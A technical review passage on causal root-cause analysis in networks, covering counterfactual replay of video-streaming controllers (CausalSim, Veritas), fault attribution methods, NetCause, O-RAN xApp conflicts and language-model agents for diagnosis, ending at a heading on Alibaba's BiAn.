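When a controller draws its actions at random from a policy, an engineer needs the random seed to reliably reproduce a logged action. Without the seed, the engineer can still calculate how likely that action was, which is often enough to test a suspected cause.

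Small errors in a log can spoil the test. In *CausalSim*, Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) re-ran the decisions of five streaming algorithms on the Puffer platform. Two versions of an algorithm called BOLA matched the log every time. BBA, which chooses bitrates by buffer level, matched in 99.993% of cases, and the mismatches were near-ties in picture quality, which the log had rounded to six decimal places. Two versions of Fugu, which uses a neural network to predict download times, failed to match in 6% and 19% of cases. The Puffer team traced this to software that read connection statistics from memory it had already released. After they fixed the bug, about 0.5% to 0.6% of decisions still did not match, so Alomar and colleagues left both versions of Fugu, the only algorithms in the group with a learned component, out of their simulations.

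When a player reported a stall, one of Puffer's logs showed it immediately and another only a few chunks later. Because of this delay, the researchers had to recalculate stalls from download times and buffer levels, which inflated the stall rates by 26% to 31%. They also found more than a million impossibly low buffer readings.

The storage needed to record decisions depends mostly on how often a component acts. A record with 100 four-byte features and 100 bytes of other data would take up 500 bytes. At that size, records of the 56 million chunk downloads that Alomar and colleagues analysed from more than ten months of streaming would take up 28 gigabytes. A RAN controller that acts every 10 milliseconds in each of 10,000 cells would produce 43 terabytes a day.

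An operator could keep such records for a few hours and save them permanently only when an alarm goes off, but a slow decline might go unnoticed until the early records are gone. Keeping a random 1% for longer would help with slow declines, though it would miss most of the decisions in a short incident. Forecasts that take six months to check need little storage because a model makes them rarely.

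### Why simple replay misleads

Once a changed input leads to a different bitrate, the log no longer describes what would have happened next. The new chunk takes a different amount of time to download, which changes the buffer level, the next decision and the start time of the next download. The engineer therefore has to simulate the rest of the session.

The usual method is trace replay, which takes the speed logged for each chunk and assumes that any other chunk would have downloaded at the same speed. This assumption is incorrect because the logged speed depends on the controller's choice as well as the network. A connection that has been idle starts slowly and speeds up as data gets through, a phase called slow start. A small chunk may finish downloading before the connection has spent much time at full speed.

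Suppose a viewer complains of a blurry picture. The controller had picked a small chunk, which downloaded at an average of 3 megabits per second, and the engineer suspects it should have picked a 4-megabyte chunk of the same scene. The player had six seconds of video in its buffer. Four megabytes are 32 megabits, so a replay at the logged speed predicts a 10.7-second download and a 4.7-second stall. The engineer concludes that the controller was right to pick the small chunk.

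In fact, the large chunk would have averaged 7 megabits per second and arrived in about 4.6 seconds, without a stall. The controller had chosen too low a bitrate, but the replay made that choice look correct.

Both speeds can come from the same link. In the slow-start model that Alomar and colleagues use for synthetic tests, the sending rate doubles with every round trip until it reaches the link's capacity. For a chunk large enough to get that far, the download time works out as

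*T* = *s*/*c* + τ, with τ = (RTT / ln 2) · [ln(*c*/*c*₀) − 1 + *c*₀/*c*]

where *s* is the chunk's size, *c* the capacity, *c*₀ the starting rate and RTT the round-trip time. The term τ is the time lost to the slow start, and it is the same for every chunk that reaches full speed. On a link of 8 megabits per second with a round trip of 140 milliseconds and a start of two 1,500-byte packets per round trip, τ is 0.58 seconds. A chunk of 0.35 megabytes then takes 0.93 seconds, most of it lost to the start, and averages 3 megabits per second. The large chunk loses the same 0.58 seconds out of 4.58 and averages 7.

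The error is reversed when the logged chunk was large and the alternative is small, so replay overestimates how fast the small chunk would download. Replaying a cautious controller's own logs therefore tends to make its caution look justified, because the simulation predicts too many stalls for a bolder controller.

Patel and colleagues note that simulators for training learned network controllers commonly look up the next logged value in the same way. CrystalBox relied on such replay for both training and testing. If an earlier controller's choices affected the logged values, CrystalBox's predictions could pass the test and still be wrong about the live network.

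A neural network trained on logs of past decisions can still mispredict the result of a different decision. Bothra, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained Fugu's download-time predictor for *Veritas* on 50 sessions with very slow links and 50 with fast ones. The streaming algorithm in those sessions had picked small chunks on slow links and large chunks on fast links, so large chunks did not consistently take longer to arrive. On a new slow link, Fugu predicted the download time of a small chunk well but badly underestimated that of a large one. The link's capacity was a confounder, a hidden condition that affects both the decision and its result.

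### CausalSim: learning the effect of a choice from a trial

CausalSim tries to separate the link's contribution to the logged speed from that of the controller's choice. It assumes that

*m* = *F*(*a*, *u*)

where *m* is the measured speed, *a* the chosen bitrate and *u* the hidden state of the network. The central assumption is that *u* would have been the same whatever the controller chose. CausalSim estimates *u* from the log, then calculates the speed for a different *a*.

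To learn *F*, it needs data from a randomised trial, such as Puffer's, which assigns each session to an algorithm at random. In a simple case, viewers average 3 megabits per second with an algorithm that always picks small chunks and 6 with one that always picks large chunks. Random assignment makes the two groups' links similar, so the larger chunks must account for the doubling. If chunk size multiplies the speed by the same factor on every link, a viewer who got 2 megabits per second with small chunks would have got 4 with large ones.

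The factor varies between real links. In the slow-start example, the large chunk downloads at 2.3 times the speed of the small one on a link of 8 megabits per second, but at only 1.06 times the speed on a link of 1 megabit per second. CausalSim therefore allows several hidden quantities, each with its own factor for each bitrate, and adds up their effects. In a synthetic test with six bitrates and 49,000 network conditions, two hidden quantities accounted for more than 99.9% of the sum of the squared speeds.

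Alomar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, data from a trial are enough to recover all the missing speeds. With six bitrates and two hidden quantities, their proof requires at least 12 sufficiently different algorithms and two measurements per step. These conditions are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary. The researchers had only four Puffer algorithms for training after setting one aside for testing, so the practical version of CausalSim uses neural networks and lacks the guarantee.

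It uses three networks. An extractor estimates *u* from the chosen bitrate and the measured speed, and a predictor uses that estimate to calculate what happens next. A discriminator tries to guess from the estimate which algorithm was running. If it can, some trace of the algorithm's choices remains in the estimate. The extractor trains to minimise

(*o* − *ô*)² − β · *L*

averaged over the data, where *o* is the next observation, *ô* the predicted one, *L* the discriminator's error and β a weight. It thus learns to help the predictor and mislead the discriminator. After training, the discriminator could do no better than give each algorithm its share of the sessions.

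### How well CausalSim's predictions held up

Alomar and colleagues left one algorithm out of the training data, simulated it on sessions that had used the others, and compared the results with its real sessions. CausalSim's predicted stall rates were off by 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for ordinary replay and 29% to 187% for a neural network trained on the logs without the correction. When the simulated algorithm made choices similar to those in the log, the uncorrected network sometimes did slightly better.

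CausalSim also ranked the two versions of BOLA in the wrong order. Their stall rates differed by only about 13%, so this method probably can't test a suspected cause whose effect is that small.

The researchers also used CausalSim to test their suspicion that the first version of BOLA had stalled 82% more than BBA in the original trial because its two parameters were badly set. They simulated more than 150 variants of the two algorithms in two days, then tested one new version of BOLA with live viewers on Puffer. Ordinary replay predicted that this version would stall 34% more than BBA. CausalSim predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than the new version, and BBA actually stalled 43% more.

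An engineer who relied on ordinary replay would have dismissed the parameters as the cause. The trial covered only one variant, and Puffer's viewers had changed in the meantime, so the closeness of 58% and 43% may be partly luck, but ordinary replay still got the direction of the effect wrong. Patel and colleagues report that Gelato later clearly beat this project's controller on stalls, so better parameters had removed only part of the avoidable stalling.

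Results for groups of viewers are weaker evidence about a single incident. If a simulator swapped two viewers' results by mistake, the group's stall rate would stay the same. Nobody can observe what a real viewer would have experienced with another algorithm, so Alomar and colleagues used a synthetic network, where they could calculate it. CausalSim's average error there was about 5%, half that of either alternative. All three methods' errors grew as the simulated session went on, which is a reason to test a suspected cause shortly before the failure rather than an hour earlier.

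The CausalSim paper also simulates the assignment of jobs to eight servers of unknown speed. Ordinary replay makes no sense here because a job's running time depends on the server. CausalSim's median error in the running time was 24%, compared with 124% for the uncorrected network. An error of 24% could still hide the effect of a modest fault.

### Veritas: working back from the state of the connection

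A company that ran no trial before an incident can't use CausalSim to investigate it. Veritas needs no trial because its developers supply the relation between capacity and measured speed themselves, as a model of TCP, the protocol that controls the connection. But Veritas also needs a log of the connection's state at the start of each download, including how much data the sender may have in transit, the round-trip time and how long the connection has been idle. Linux servers can report these values.

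Veritas divides a session into intervals of five seconds and assumes that capacity is constant within each one, at a multiple of 0.5 megabits per second. From one interval to the next, capacity can stay the same or move one step up or down. For each possible capacity *c*, the TCP model *f* predicts a download speed, and Veritas treats the measured speed as

*Y* ~ Normal(*f*(*c*, *W*, *S*), σ²)

where *W* is the state of the connection, *S* the size of the chunk and σ² the variance of the model's errors. A measured speed that the model predicts well makes a capacity more plausible, and so does a capacity close to those of neighbouring intervals. Veritas draws several likely histories of the link, five by default, and replays the session on each. The engineer gets a range of outcomes instead of one number.

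Veritas assumes that the viewer's own downloads do not affect the link's capacity. Its TCP model ignores packet loss, which is a limitation when the failure being investigated may involve loss. Veritas also cannot predict the effect of switching to another version of TCP.

Bothra and colleagues tested how well Veritas predicts the effect of using a different algorithm, a larger buffer or a higher set of video qualities. They used an emulated network, so they knew the true capacity and could rerun each session with the change in place. With the higher qualities, ordinary replay predicted that a typical session would spend 6.7% of its time stalled, while Veritas correctly predicted almost no stalls.

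These tests check individual sessions, which was not possible with Puffer's data, but they lack the variety of real viewers' connections. A researcher's page at Purdue University describes a later validation on data from real video sessions, where the results were often close to those from the true capacity. Alomar and colleagues suggest comparing the two methods on real streaming data, which would help an operator with both a trial and connection records choose between them.

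### When the hidden state cannot be recovered

Some logs could have come from links of very different speeds. On the connection in the earlier example, a 0.1-megabyte chunk would finish before the sender reached full speed on any link faster than about 4 megabits per second, so it would average 1.2 megabits per second on all of them. A 4-megabyte chunk would then take 6.9 seconds on a link of 5 megabits per second and 1.6 seconds on one of 50. With six seconds of video in the buffer, only the slower download would cause a stall, and the engineer cannot tell from the small chunk whether to expect one.

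Veritas can narrow the range if the player downloaded larger chunks shortly before or after. In one of Bothra and colleagues' sessions, the controller chose small chunks for the first two minutes. The five estimated histories of the link differed noticeably over that period but agreed closely later, when the chunks were larger. If a controller picks only small chunks during an incident, perhaps because of the fault under investigation, its log may not contain enough information to show whether it was too cautious.

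A randomised trial can fill this gap for future incidents by giving some viewers on similar links larger chunks. However, some of those viewers will get worse service, and rare conditions may hardly occur during the trial. A trial also cannot test what would have happened in a past incident. Sruthi, Rao and Ribeiro, in *Pitfalls of data-driven networking*, argue that operators should collect data with such what-if questions in mind. A streaming service could, for example, record the state of the connection and occasionally try a larger chunk when the buffer is full enough to make a stall unlikely.

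Neither CausalSim nor Veritas can help when the suspected cause changes the hidden conditions. Alomar and colleagues give the example of a routing change, which sends the video over different links with different traffic. Radio networks have the same problem. If a controller had moved 50 phones out of a crowded cell, the neighbouring cell would have become busier, so a simulation that uses the neighbour's logged load would overstate the benefit of the move. The engineer needs a model of both cells and how they affect each other.

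### Digital twins as a test of causes

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a live network. It can represent many cells or links at once, so an engineer can remove a suspected fault in the twin and see whether the service recovers. The reliability of the result depends on how accurately the twin models the network's response to a change, and a close match with past measurements is weak evidence of that accuracy. In the CausalSim study, the uncorrected neural network was trained on millions of real downloads, but its predicted stall rates for an unfamiliar algorithm were still off by up to 187%.

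A better check uses a change that the operator has already made. Suppose the operator raised the transmission power at 20 base stations in March. An engineer can set up the twin with data from before the change, apply the new power levels, and compare the predicted throughput with what users got afterwards. The test should include neighbouring cells, where extra power causes interference. If the twin fails, engineers should not use it to rule out transmission power as the cause of a later failure. If it passes, they can place some trust in it for changes of a similar kind and size, but not for, say, a fault in the scheduling software.

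## Finding the responsible component among many

Replaying a controller's decisions tests a cause that an engineer already suspects. In a large network, the engineer may suspect dozens of devices, because a fault in one sets off alarms in others that depend on it. The engineer has to find out which devices introduced an error and which only passed it on.

### How a fault spreads

Faults spread along physical, logical and control dependencies. A cut fibre takes down every link that runs through it. Routers that exchanged routes over those links lose contact with each other and reroute their traffic, which may congest a link in another city. If a controller becomes unreachable, the routers it manages may keep using outdated instructions.

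*NETCAUSE* (Chraim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a large cloud provider's network in which two routers were dropping customers' packets. A graph of everything within two steps of the routers had 113 nodes and 868 connections. The cause lay in two of those nodes, a pair of controllers that had become unreachable minutes earlier. The controllers were linked to the routers indirectly, through a node that represents a whole group of devices.

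An engineer who started with the closest device or the latest alarm could easily have looked in the wrong place. The most prominent alarm can also mislead, as the failing storage service did in Cloudflare's outage.

### Measuring what each component added

Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, offer a way to calculate how much each component contributed to an abnormal value. Their method needs a causal graph without loops, in which an arrow runs from each quantity to those it directly affects. Each quantity *X*ⱼ also needs an equation

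*X*ⱼ = *f*ⱼ(PAⱼ, *N*ⱼ)

where PAⱼ stands for its direct causes in the graph and *N*ⱼ is a noise term. The noise covers everything that the direct causes do not account for, such as an overloaded processor or a new bug. An engineer must be able to work out the noise from the measured values.

For example, suppose a web portal asks a login server to check each customer, and the login server asks a name server for an address. Requests go from the portal towards the name server, so delays spread in the opposite direction. In milliseconds above the normal delay, the equations are

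*X*₁ = *N*₁, *X*₂ = *X*₁ + *N*₂, *X*₃ = *X*₂ + *N*₃

for the name server, login server and portal. Each noise term normally follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One morning the three delays are 3, 4.5 and 6, and subtraction gives the noise:

| Component | Delay above normal | In standard deviations | Own noise | Share of the portal's anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
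| Name server | 3.0 ms | 3.0 | 3.0 | 62% |
| Login server | 4.5 ms | 3.2 | 1.5 | 19% |
| Portal | 6.0 ms | 3.5 | 1.5 | 19% |

The portal's delay is the most abnormal, but the name server added the most to it. If the portal's alarm goes off at 4 milliseconds, setting the name server's noise term, *N*₁, to 0 lowers the portal's delay to 3 milliseconds and stops the alarm. Setting either of the other noise terms to 0 leaves the delay at 4.5 milliseconds, so the alarm continues.

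The full method draws a new noise value from its normal range instead of setting it to 0. It scores an anomaly by its rarity, *S* = −ln P(*X*₃ ≥ 6), which is 8.23 here because such a delay has a probability of about 1 in 3,800. The contribution of component *j* is

*C*(*j* | *I*) = ln [ P_*I* / P_*I*∪{*j*} ]

where P_*I* is the probability of a delay of at least 6 when the noise terms in the set *I* are new draws and the rest keep their observed values. With only *N*₁ redrawn, the probability is 0.13%. With only *N*₂ redrawn, it is 6.7%. The contribution depends on which terms are already in *I*, so the method averages over all orders, as SHAP does. This gives 5.09 for the name server and 1.57 for each of the others, which add up to 8.23.

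With normal delays as the baseline, ordinary SHAP would instead give the login server a score of 4.5 and the name server 0. This is because a model that predicts the portal's delay from the other two would return the login server's delay, *X*₂, which already includes the name server's. The scores describe the model correctly, but an engineer who relied on them would check the wrong machine.

The loudest alarm is still a useful clue if alarms are scored by rarity. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, proves that when one quantity has a score of at least *c*, the probability that another has a score of at least *c* + Δ is at most e^(−Δ). The portal's score exceeds the name server's by 1.6, which gives a bound of 20%. A gap of 3 gives 5%. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*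 (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, that in graphs with at most one path between any two nodes, anomalies with small scores are unlikely to cause those with larger ones. An engineer can therefore give low priority to components that look almost normal. This does not hold if an operator ranks alarms by fixed thresholds or by type of device.

### Wrong graphs and hidden causes

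If the engineer leaves out the arrow from the name server to the login server, the name server is no longer upstream of the portal and its share drops to zero. The login server then appears to have added all 4.5 milliseconds.

Budhathoki and colleagues tested the effect of missing arrows on 1,000 random graphs with linear equations, planting one to five faults at a time. With the correct graph, their method ranked the faults better than a simple comparison of each value's distance from its average. Its rankings got worse as they deleted 10%, 20% and 40% of the arrows, but never worse than the simple comparison. They warn against generalising from this, because equations of a completely wrong form could make the results meaningless. The simulations also did not include reversed arrows, which could mislead an engineer in other ways.

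An unobserved common cause distorts the equations. Suppose the login server and the portal run on the same machine, whose unrecorded load adds the same delay to both. If the load accounts for half the variance of the login server's delay, a regression on past data will estimate that each extra millisecond there adds 1.5 milliseconds at the portal, when it actually adds 1. If the shared machine then fails, the analysis will attribute the failure to the programs running on it, because the machine is not in the graph.

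Budhathoki and colleagues point out that the right equations would give valid answers despite the hidden cause, but learning them from data is difficult. In their only real-world case, extreme flows on an English river, weather affected all the measuring stations at once. They therefore assumed that water from the tributaries adds up downstream instead of fitting that equation to data. Networks have some similar relations, such as the agreement between byte counters at both ends of a link, but no comparable rule fixes how a learned controller will respond.

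Even with a correct graph, failure data is scarce. Orchard and colleagues note that engineers often have only one or a few samples from after the fault began. In an early version of that paper, Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024) add that the calculation relies on the equations at values that rarely occur, where little data supports them.

Budhathoki's method also does not allow loops, such as the one between a sender's rate and the latency on its path. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda, 2025) studies linear systems with loops and an unknown graph. If the disturbance is strong enough, its method narrows the search to the true root causes and those of their direct causes that lie on the same loop. If either a sender or the queue it fills were the root cause, the shortlist would contain both.

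Most methods of this kind locate an anomaly without establishing how it arose. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) aims to do both. In the portal example, a faulty clock on the login server might produce readings of 0, 4 and 0, which would make the noise terms 0, 4 and −4. A real delay at the login server would have reached the portal, so the adjacent, opposite noise terms suggest a false reading.

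### NetCause: deleting one event at a time

Chraim and colleagues at Amazon Web Services built NetCause, a system that learns from past incidents how faults usually spread, so they don't have to write an equation for every device.

For each incident, NetCause builds a graph of the devices, sites and metropolitan areas around the packet loss. Every node has 27 yes-or-no entries per minute. Fifteen record faults, such as a hardware error or a failed link, and twelve record actions, such as maintenance or a configuration change. A small neural network learns to predict the next minute's entries. The researchers trained it on more than 1,500 incidents from six months of operation. They did not have to label causes because the next minute's entries serve as the correct answer.

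To rank the candidates, NetCause deletes one fault or action from the recorded history and measures how much the predictions change:

TCI = Σ *w*(*t*) · |ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *h*) − ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *h′*)|

TCI is the total causal influence, *x*ₜ is the recorded entries at minute *t*, *h* is the history before that minute, and *h′* is the same history without the candidate. The sum covers all nodes from the candidate's start until the packet loss, and *w*(*t*) gives more weight to later minutes.

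Because the sum covers the whole graph, a fault that disturbed many unrelated devices could rank above the one that caused the packet loss. Because of the absolute value, an action that relieved the problem can also score as high as one that made it worse. The altered history also keeps all the other recorded events. If a controller fault caused a router fault, the model may still predict the packet loss from the router fault, so deleting the controller fault makes too little difference. Chraim and colleagues also describe rolling the model forward from the deletion, which might reduce this problem, but their formula does not show how.

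They tested NetCause on 31 incidents whose causes experts had labelled. The table shows in how many of them each method ranked a true root cause first or among the top five:

| Method | First | Top five |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent event | 0 | 8 |
| Closest event | 2 | 17 |
| Rule combining time, distance and severity | 6 | 15 |
| NetCause | 11 | 17 |

NetCause's first choice was correct in 35.5% of incidents, compared with 19.4% for the rule. The paper's abstract reports this difference of 16.1 percentage points as a "16.1% accuracy improvement". An average incident had 67 candidates, of which 5.4 were true root causes, and finding any one of them counted as a success. A random choice would have been right in about three incidents, so choosing the most recent or the closest event did no better than chance.

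The rule may have been a weak baseline. It gave 60% of its weight to how recent an event was, the criterion that performed worst when used alone, and only 10% to distance. Different weights might have narrowed the gap.

### What 31 incidents can establish

The sample is large enough to show that NetCause ranks a true cause first more often than recency or distance alone. It is too small to show that NetCause does so more often than the rule, because the net difference between them is only five incidents. An exact McNemar test considers only the incidents where one method was right and the other wrong. The case most favourable to NetCause would be five incidents where only NetCause was right and none where only the rule was right. Two equally good methods would still produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

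If only the rule was right in two incidents and only NetCause was right in seven, that figure rises to 18%. At those rates, a study would need about 85 labelled incidents to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. NetCause's accuracy is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 53%.

Some problems would remain even with more incidents. The experts labelled the most upstream signal they could find, which may be a symptom of something nobody recorded. Thresholds and rules for suppressing alarms had already filtered or delayed the signals. Chraim and colleagues also assume that no hidden cause affects both earlier and later states of the network. A learned controller that makes poor choices without raising an alarm would not be among the candidates.

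NetCause can reduce 67 candidates to five in less than 30 seconds for most incidents, without a graphics processor. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) mention that causal methods need little computing power and produce readable results, and ask how language-model agents could complement them. However, an engineer willing to check five candidates would have done just as well here by sorting the full list by distance. NetCause's advantage over sorting by distance is in its first choice, which matters most for automatic repair, but that choice was wrong in 20 of the 31 incidents.

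### Ericsson's sequence of events

The order in which measurements change is another clue, since a cause must come before its effects. In *Causal Intervention Sequence Analysis for Fault Tracking in Radio Access Networks*, Shi, Philip and colleagues (2025) applied this idea at Ericsson to overloaded cells in a 4G network. They defined a fault as download throughput below 500 kilobits per second and compared 60 KPIs, measured every 15 seconds, between about half an hour of normal operation and half an hour of the fault.

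One algorithm adds a variable that is 0 in normal operation and 1 during the fault, then looks for KPIs whose change the other KPIs cannot account for. It builds a causal graph of these KPIs from the normal data. It then finds when each one began to deviate and treats the KPI that deviated first as the most likely root cause.

The evidence for this method comes from Monte Carlo tests, in which Shi and colleagues ran the algorithm between 10 and 50 times with different random subsets of KPIs and counted how often it selected each KPI. It always selected the number of connected users, and it selected the load on the control channel about 45% of the time.

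These runs test whether the algorithm's selections are consistent on the same data, but not whether they are correct. The researchers did not plant a known fault or compare the results with an independent diagnosis, so an algorithm that selected the same wrong KPI every time would look equally reliable. The researchers also treat a falling spread in the selection rate as a sign of reliability, but their formula for the spread, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), falls as the number of runs *n* increases for any rate *p* between 0 and 1. The tests therefore do not support the paper's claim that the method finds the correct sequence with high precision.

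The sequence also changed when the researchers lowered the significance threshold from 0.1 to 0.05. A noisy KPI has to move further than a steady one before a test detects the change, so the first deviation the algorithm detects may not be the first that occurred.

### When several xApps control one cell

All these methods look for a faulty component. When several xApps control the same cell, they can conflict and make the service worse even though none of them is faulty. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the Open RAN specifications, classifies these conflicts as direct, indirect or implicit.

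In a direct conflict, two xApps set the same parameter, such as the number of resource blocks (units of radio capacity) given to a slice (a part of the network reserved for one kind of service). In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect the same KPI. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) gives the example of one xApp that allocates resource blocks and another that sets transmission power, both of which change download speeds. Its example of an implicit conflict is an xApp that adjusts a cell's bandwidth to use the spectrum more efficiently, which changes the number of blocks that a second xApp can divide among slices.

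According to *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024), indirect and implicit conflicts differ only in whether the dependency between the parameters is observable. An implicit conflict therefore becomes an indirect one once engineers discover the dependency, even though the network hasn't changed.

This matters for systems that diagnose conflicts from a stored map. The system in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) waits until a KPI misses its target, looks up the latest parameter changed by any xApp, and classifies the conflict by the known links between parameters, KPIs and xApps. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) treats an effect missing from the map as an implicit conflict. Starting from the latest change resembles the recency method that never ranked a true cause first in the NetCause test. It may work better for xApps, whose effects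 can appear quickly, but if several xApps act every second, the latest change could easily be unrelated to the missed target. *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (2026) proposes learning the map from network measurements and searching it for all three kinds of conflict.

A testbed experiment in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) shows that requests that are reasonable individually can be impossible to meet together. Three copies of an xApp each guaranteed one phone 40% of the capacity, a total of 120%. Each guarantee also exceeded the limit that another xApp had set for the phone's slice. The detector logged 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts. Every time the three copies acted together, they produced three direct conflicts and one indirect one, and the detector ignored repeats within 20 seconds. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how common each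 kind is in a live network, and they don't measure the effect on users.

### Predicting conflicts with PACIFISTA

Brach del Prever and colleagues measured how a conflict between two xApps affects throughput. The first, meant to maximise throughput, delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second when it ran alone. The second, meant to save energy, used only about 5 of the 50 resource blocks when it ran alone. When both ran together, throughput was about half that of the first xApp alone, and the cell used more blocks than with the second alone. The allocation swung back and forth because each xApp kept overwriting the other's setting.

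Both programs worked as designed, but they were simpler than their descriptions suggest. Each drew its allocations at random around a fixed average and did not react to the network. A conflict can therefore arise without any learned behaviour, though the loss may differ in size for learned xApps that respond to each other's effects.

PACIFISTA tries to predict such conflicts before an operator deploys the programs. It runs each xApp in a test environment and records how often it chooses each setting and how often each KPI value occurs. The researchers collected at least 3,000 samples per xApp and slice. A graph of which program sets which parameter, and which parameter affects which KPI, shows where two programs could conflict. To estimate how serious the conflict is, PACIFISTA compares their recorded distributions:

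*D* = √[ (1/*L*) ∫ |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)| d*x* ]

Here *F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*) are the shares of samples with a value of at most *x* under each program, and *L* is the range of the values. The severity of a conflict is the average distance over the KPIs the operator cares about, in this case throughput and the amount of data waiting to be sent.

Two programs with similar policies had a severity of 0.21, and throughput in the mobile broadband slice fell by 16.4%. Two with very different policies had a severity of 0.59, and throughput fell by 31.8%. An operator who sets the severity limit at 0.25 would allow only the first pair. The paper reports a loss of about 50% for the second pair in the opening demonstration and does not explain why the two figures differ.

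A conflict that harms one service can help another. In the first pair, the second program gave a slice for delay-sensitive traffic 51% more blocks than the first program did, and the data waiting in that slice fell by 84%. An operator therefore has to decide which KPIs count before interpreting a conflict's severity.

The tests used one emulated base station and six phones within 50 metres of it. Brach del Prever and colleagues leave for future work how to calculate the expected loss from the severity and how much the timing of the programs' actions matters. Timing is a serious gap because the recorded distributions ignore it. If two xApps each give a slice 10 blocks half the time and 40 blocks the other half, the distance between their distributions is 0, even if one always chooses 10 when the other chooses 40.

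PACIFISTA can also run several programs together and profile them as one. This would reveal the effects of timing, but the number of tests grows quickly. Twenty xApps form 190 pairs, and each pair needs testing under every relevant level of traffic and signal quality.

### Why separate explanations miss the interaction

Explaining each xApp's model separately has the same weakness as profiling each program separately. Suppose the throughput and energy xApps were learned controllers. An explanation of the throughput xApp might attribute a larger allocation to low throughput, while an explanation of the energy xApp might attribute a smaller allocation to the high number of blocks in use. Both explanations could be completely faithful to their models without mentioning the other xApp, because its actions reach the model only as changes in network state.

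Suppose a phone gets 3 megabits per second with neither program running, 4 with either one alone and 2 with both. Each program alone adds 1, so the phone would get 5 with both running if their effects added up. The shortfall of 3 comes from the combination, and engineers cannot find it by testing or explaining one program with the other switched off.

Causal attribution can miss it too. If engineers fitted the throughput equation to periods when at most one program was running, it would predict 5. The observed value of 2 would then give throughput a noise term of −3, while both programs looked normal. An equation that included the interaction would predict 2, and no noise term would be abnormal.

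Switching off either xApp brings throughput back to 4, so calling one of them the root cause would be arbitrary. A better candidate is that nobody tested the two together, or that no rule sets which one controls the cell. To recognise such a case, an engineer needs synchronised logs, as well as measurements from comparable periods with neither xApp running, with only one, and with both.

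## Language models as investigators of network faults

Recognising a conflict between two xApps, or finding the faulty device behind a hundred alarms, requires collecting logs from many systems, comparing them and deciding what to check next. Operators now give part of this work to agents, which are language models that can call tools such as database queries, read the results and choose their next step. Agents can follow leads that nobody wrote a rule for. But they are also learned components, so an engineer who doubts an agent's diagnosis has a second opaque system to deal with.

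### The working loop

An agent usually starts from an alarm and a set of KPIs. It forms a hypothesis, runs a query to test it, reads the result and revises the hypothesis. Once it settles on a cause, it writes a diagnosis.

An agent's diagnosis depends heavily on which queries it runs. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which a slow disk on a storage node delayed the services that depended on it. The agent blamed an advertising service that was always noisy and never looked at the storage machines. When the researchers gave the same agent an overview of the available data and told it to check its draft conclusion against the evidence, it found the storage node.

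Designs differ in how much freedom they give the model. OpenRCA, a benchmark of software failures, includes RCA-Agent, in which a planner directs an executor to write and run Python code on the raw data. *EviRCA* (2026) criticises this approach as costly and unstable, and instead uses an ordinary program to extract the evidence, leaving only the final reasoning to the language model.

### QoEReasoner: from a slow session to a chain of causes

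*QoEReasoner* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses individual user sessions on a live mobile network. It takes a time series of KPIs from several protocol layers and outputs a chain of causes. For example, interference corrupts data on its way to the phone, the base station resends it, delay builds up, and the user notices.

Language models did badly at this when they worked directly from the numbers. They tended to classify healthy sessions as degraded, and small changes in prompt wording altered their answers. QoEReasoner therefore uses conventional programs to summarise trends and small neural networks to detect degradation and suggest a category of cause. A language model decides which tool to run next and when to stop.

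To build the chain, QoEReasoner first uses a neural network to find past sessions with similar KPIs, whose chains experts have validated. A language model then splits each candidate chain into links and checks every link against the current session. For a link from interference to retransmissions, the model checks whether retransmissions rose and classifies the evidence as supporting, missing or contrary. An expert-written knowledge base lists the possible links and the KPI changes each should produce. QoEReasoner ranks the chains by their combined similarity and evidence scores, and a language model writes the report.

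The dataset has 300 sessions, 130 of them degraded, with six categories of cause and 21 possible chains. The table shows how often each system identified the right category and how often it recovered the whole chain.

| System | Right category | Whole chain right |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Best neural classifier | 31.4% | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 36.2% | 0% |
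| GPT-5.2 with RCA-Agent | 17.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 with QoEReasoner | 67.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B with QoEReasoner | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with QoEReasoner | 57.1% | 28.6% |

Nearly all these percentages are multiples of 1/70, so the test apparently covered 70 sessions. With so few sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the best category result runs from about 55% to 77%. The comparison also favours QoEReasoner because the other systems lacked its knowledge base and past cases.

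Most of the accuracy in identifying the correct chain comes from the search for similar cases. Before any language model had checked the links, the correct chain already ranked first in 34.3% of sessions. The check left this share practically unchanged, and combining the search and check scores raised it to 40.0%, a gain of about four sessions. Language models seem to matter even less for detecting degradation. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave identical results, catching 87% of degraded sessions with false alarms on 15% of healthy ones, so the trained classifier probably made most of those decisions.

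A diagnosis takes about three minutes, compared with 30 to 60 for an expert, and one worked example cost about two cents. But QoEReasoner can only choose among known chains. If a new xApp caused the delay and neither the bank nor the knowledge base had an entry for it, the report would describe the closest known fault. QoEReasoner also assumes that one chain dominates each session. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real faults can overlap, which is partly why it returns several candidate chains.

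### BiAn in Alibaba's network

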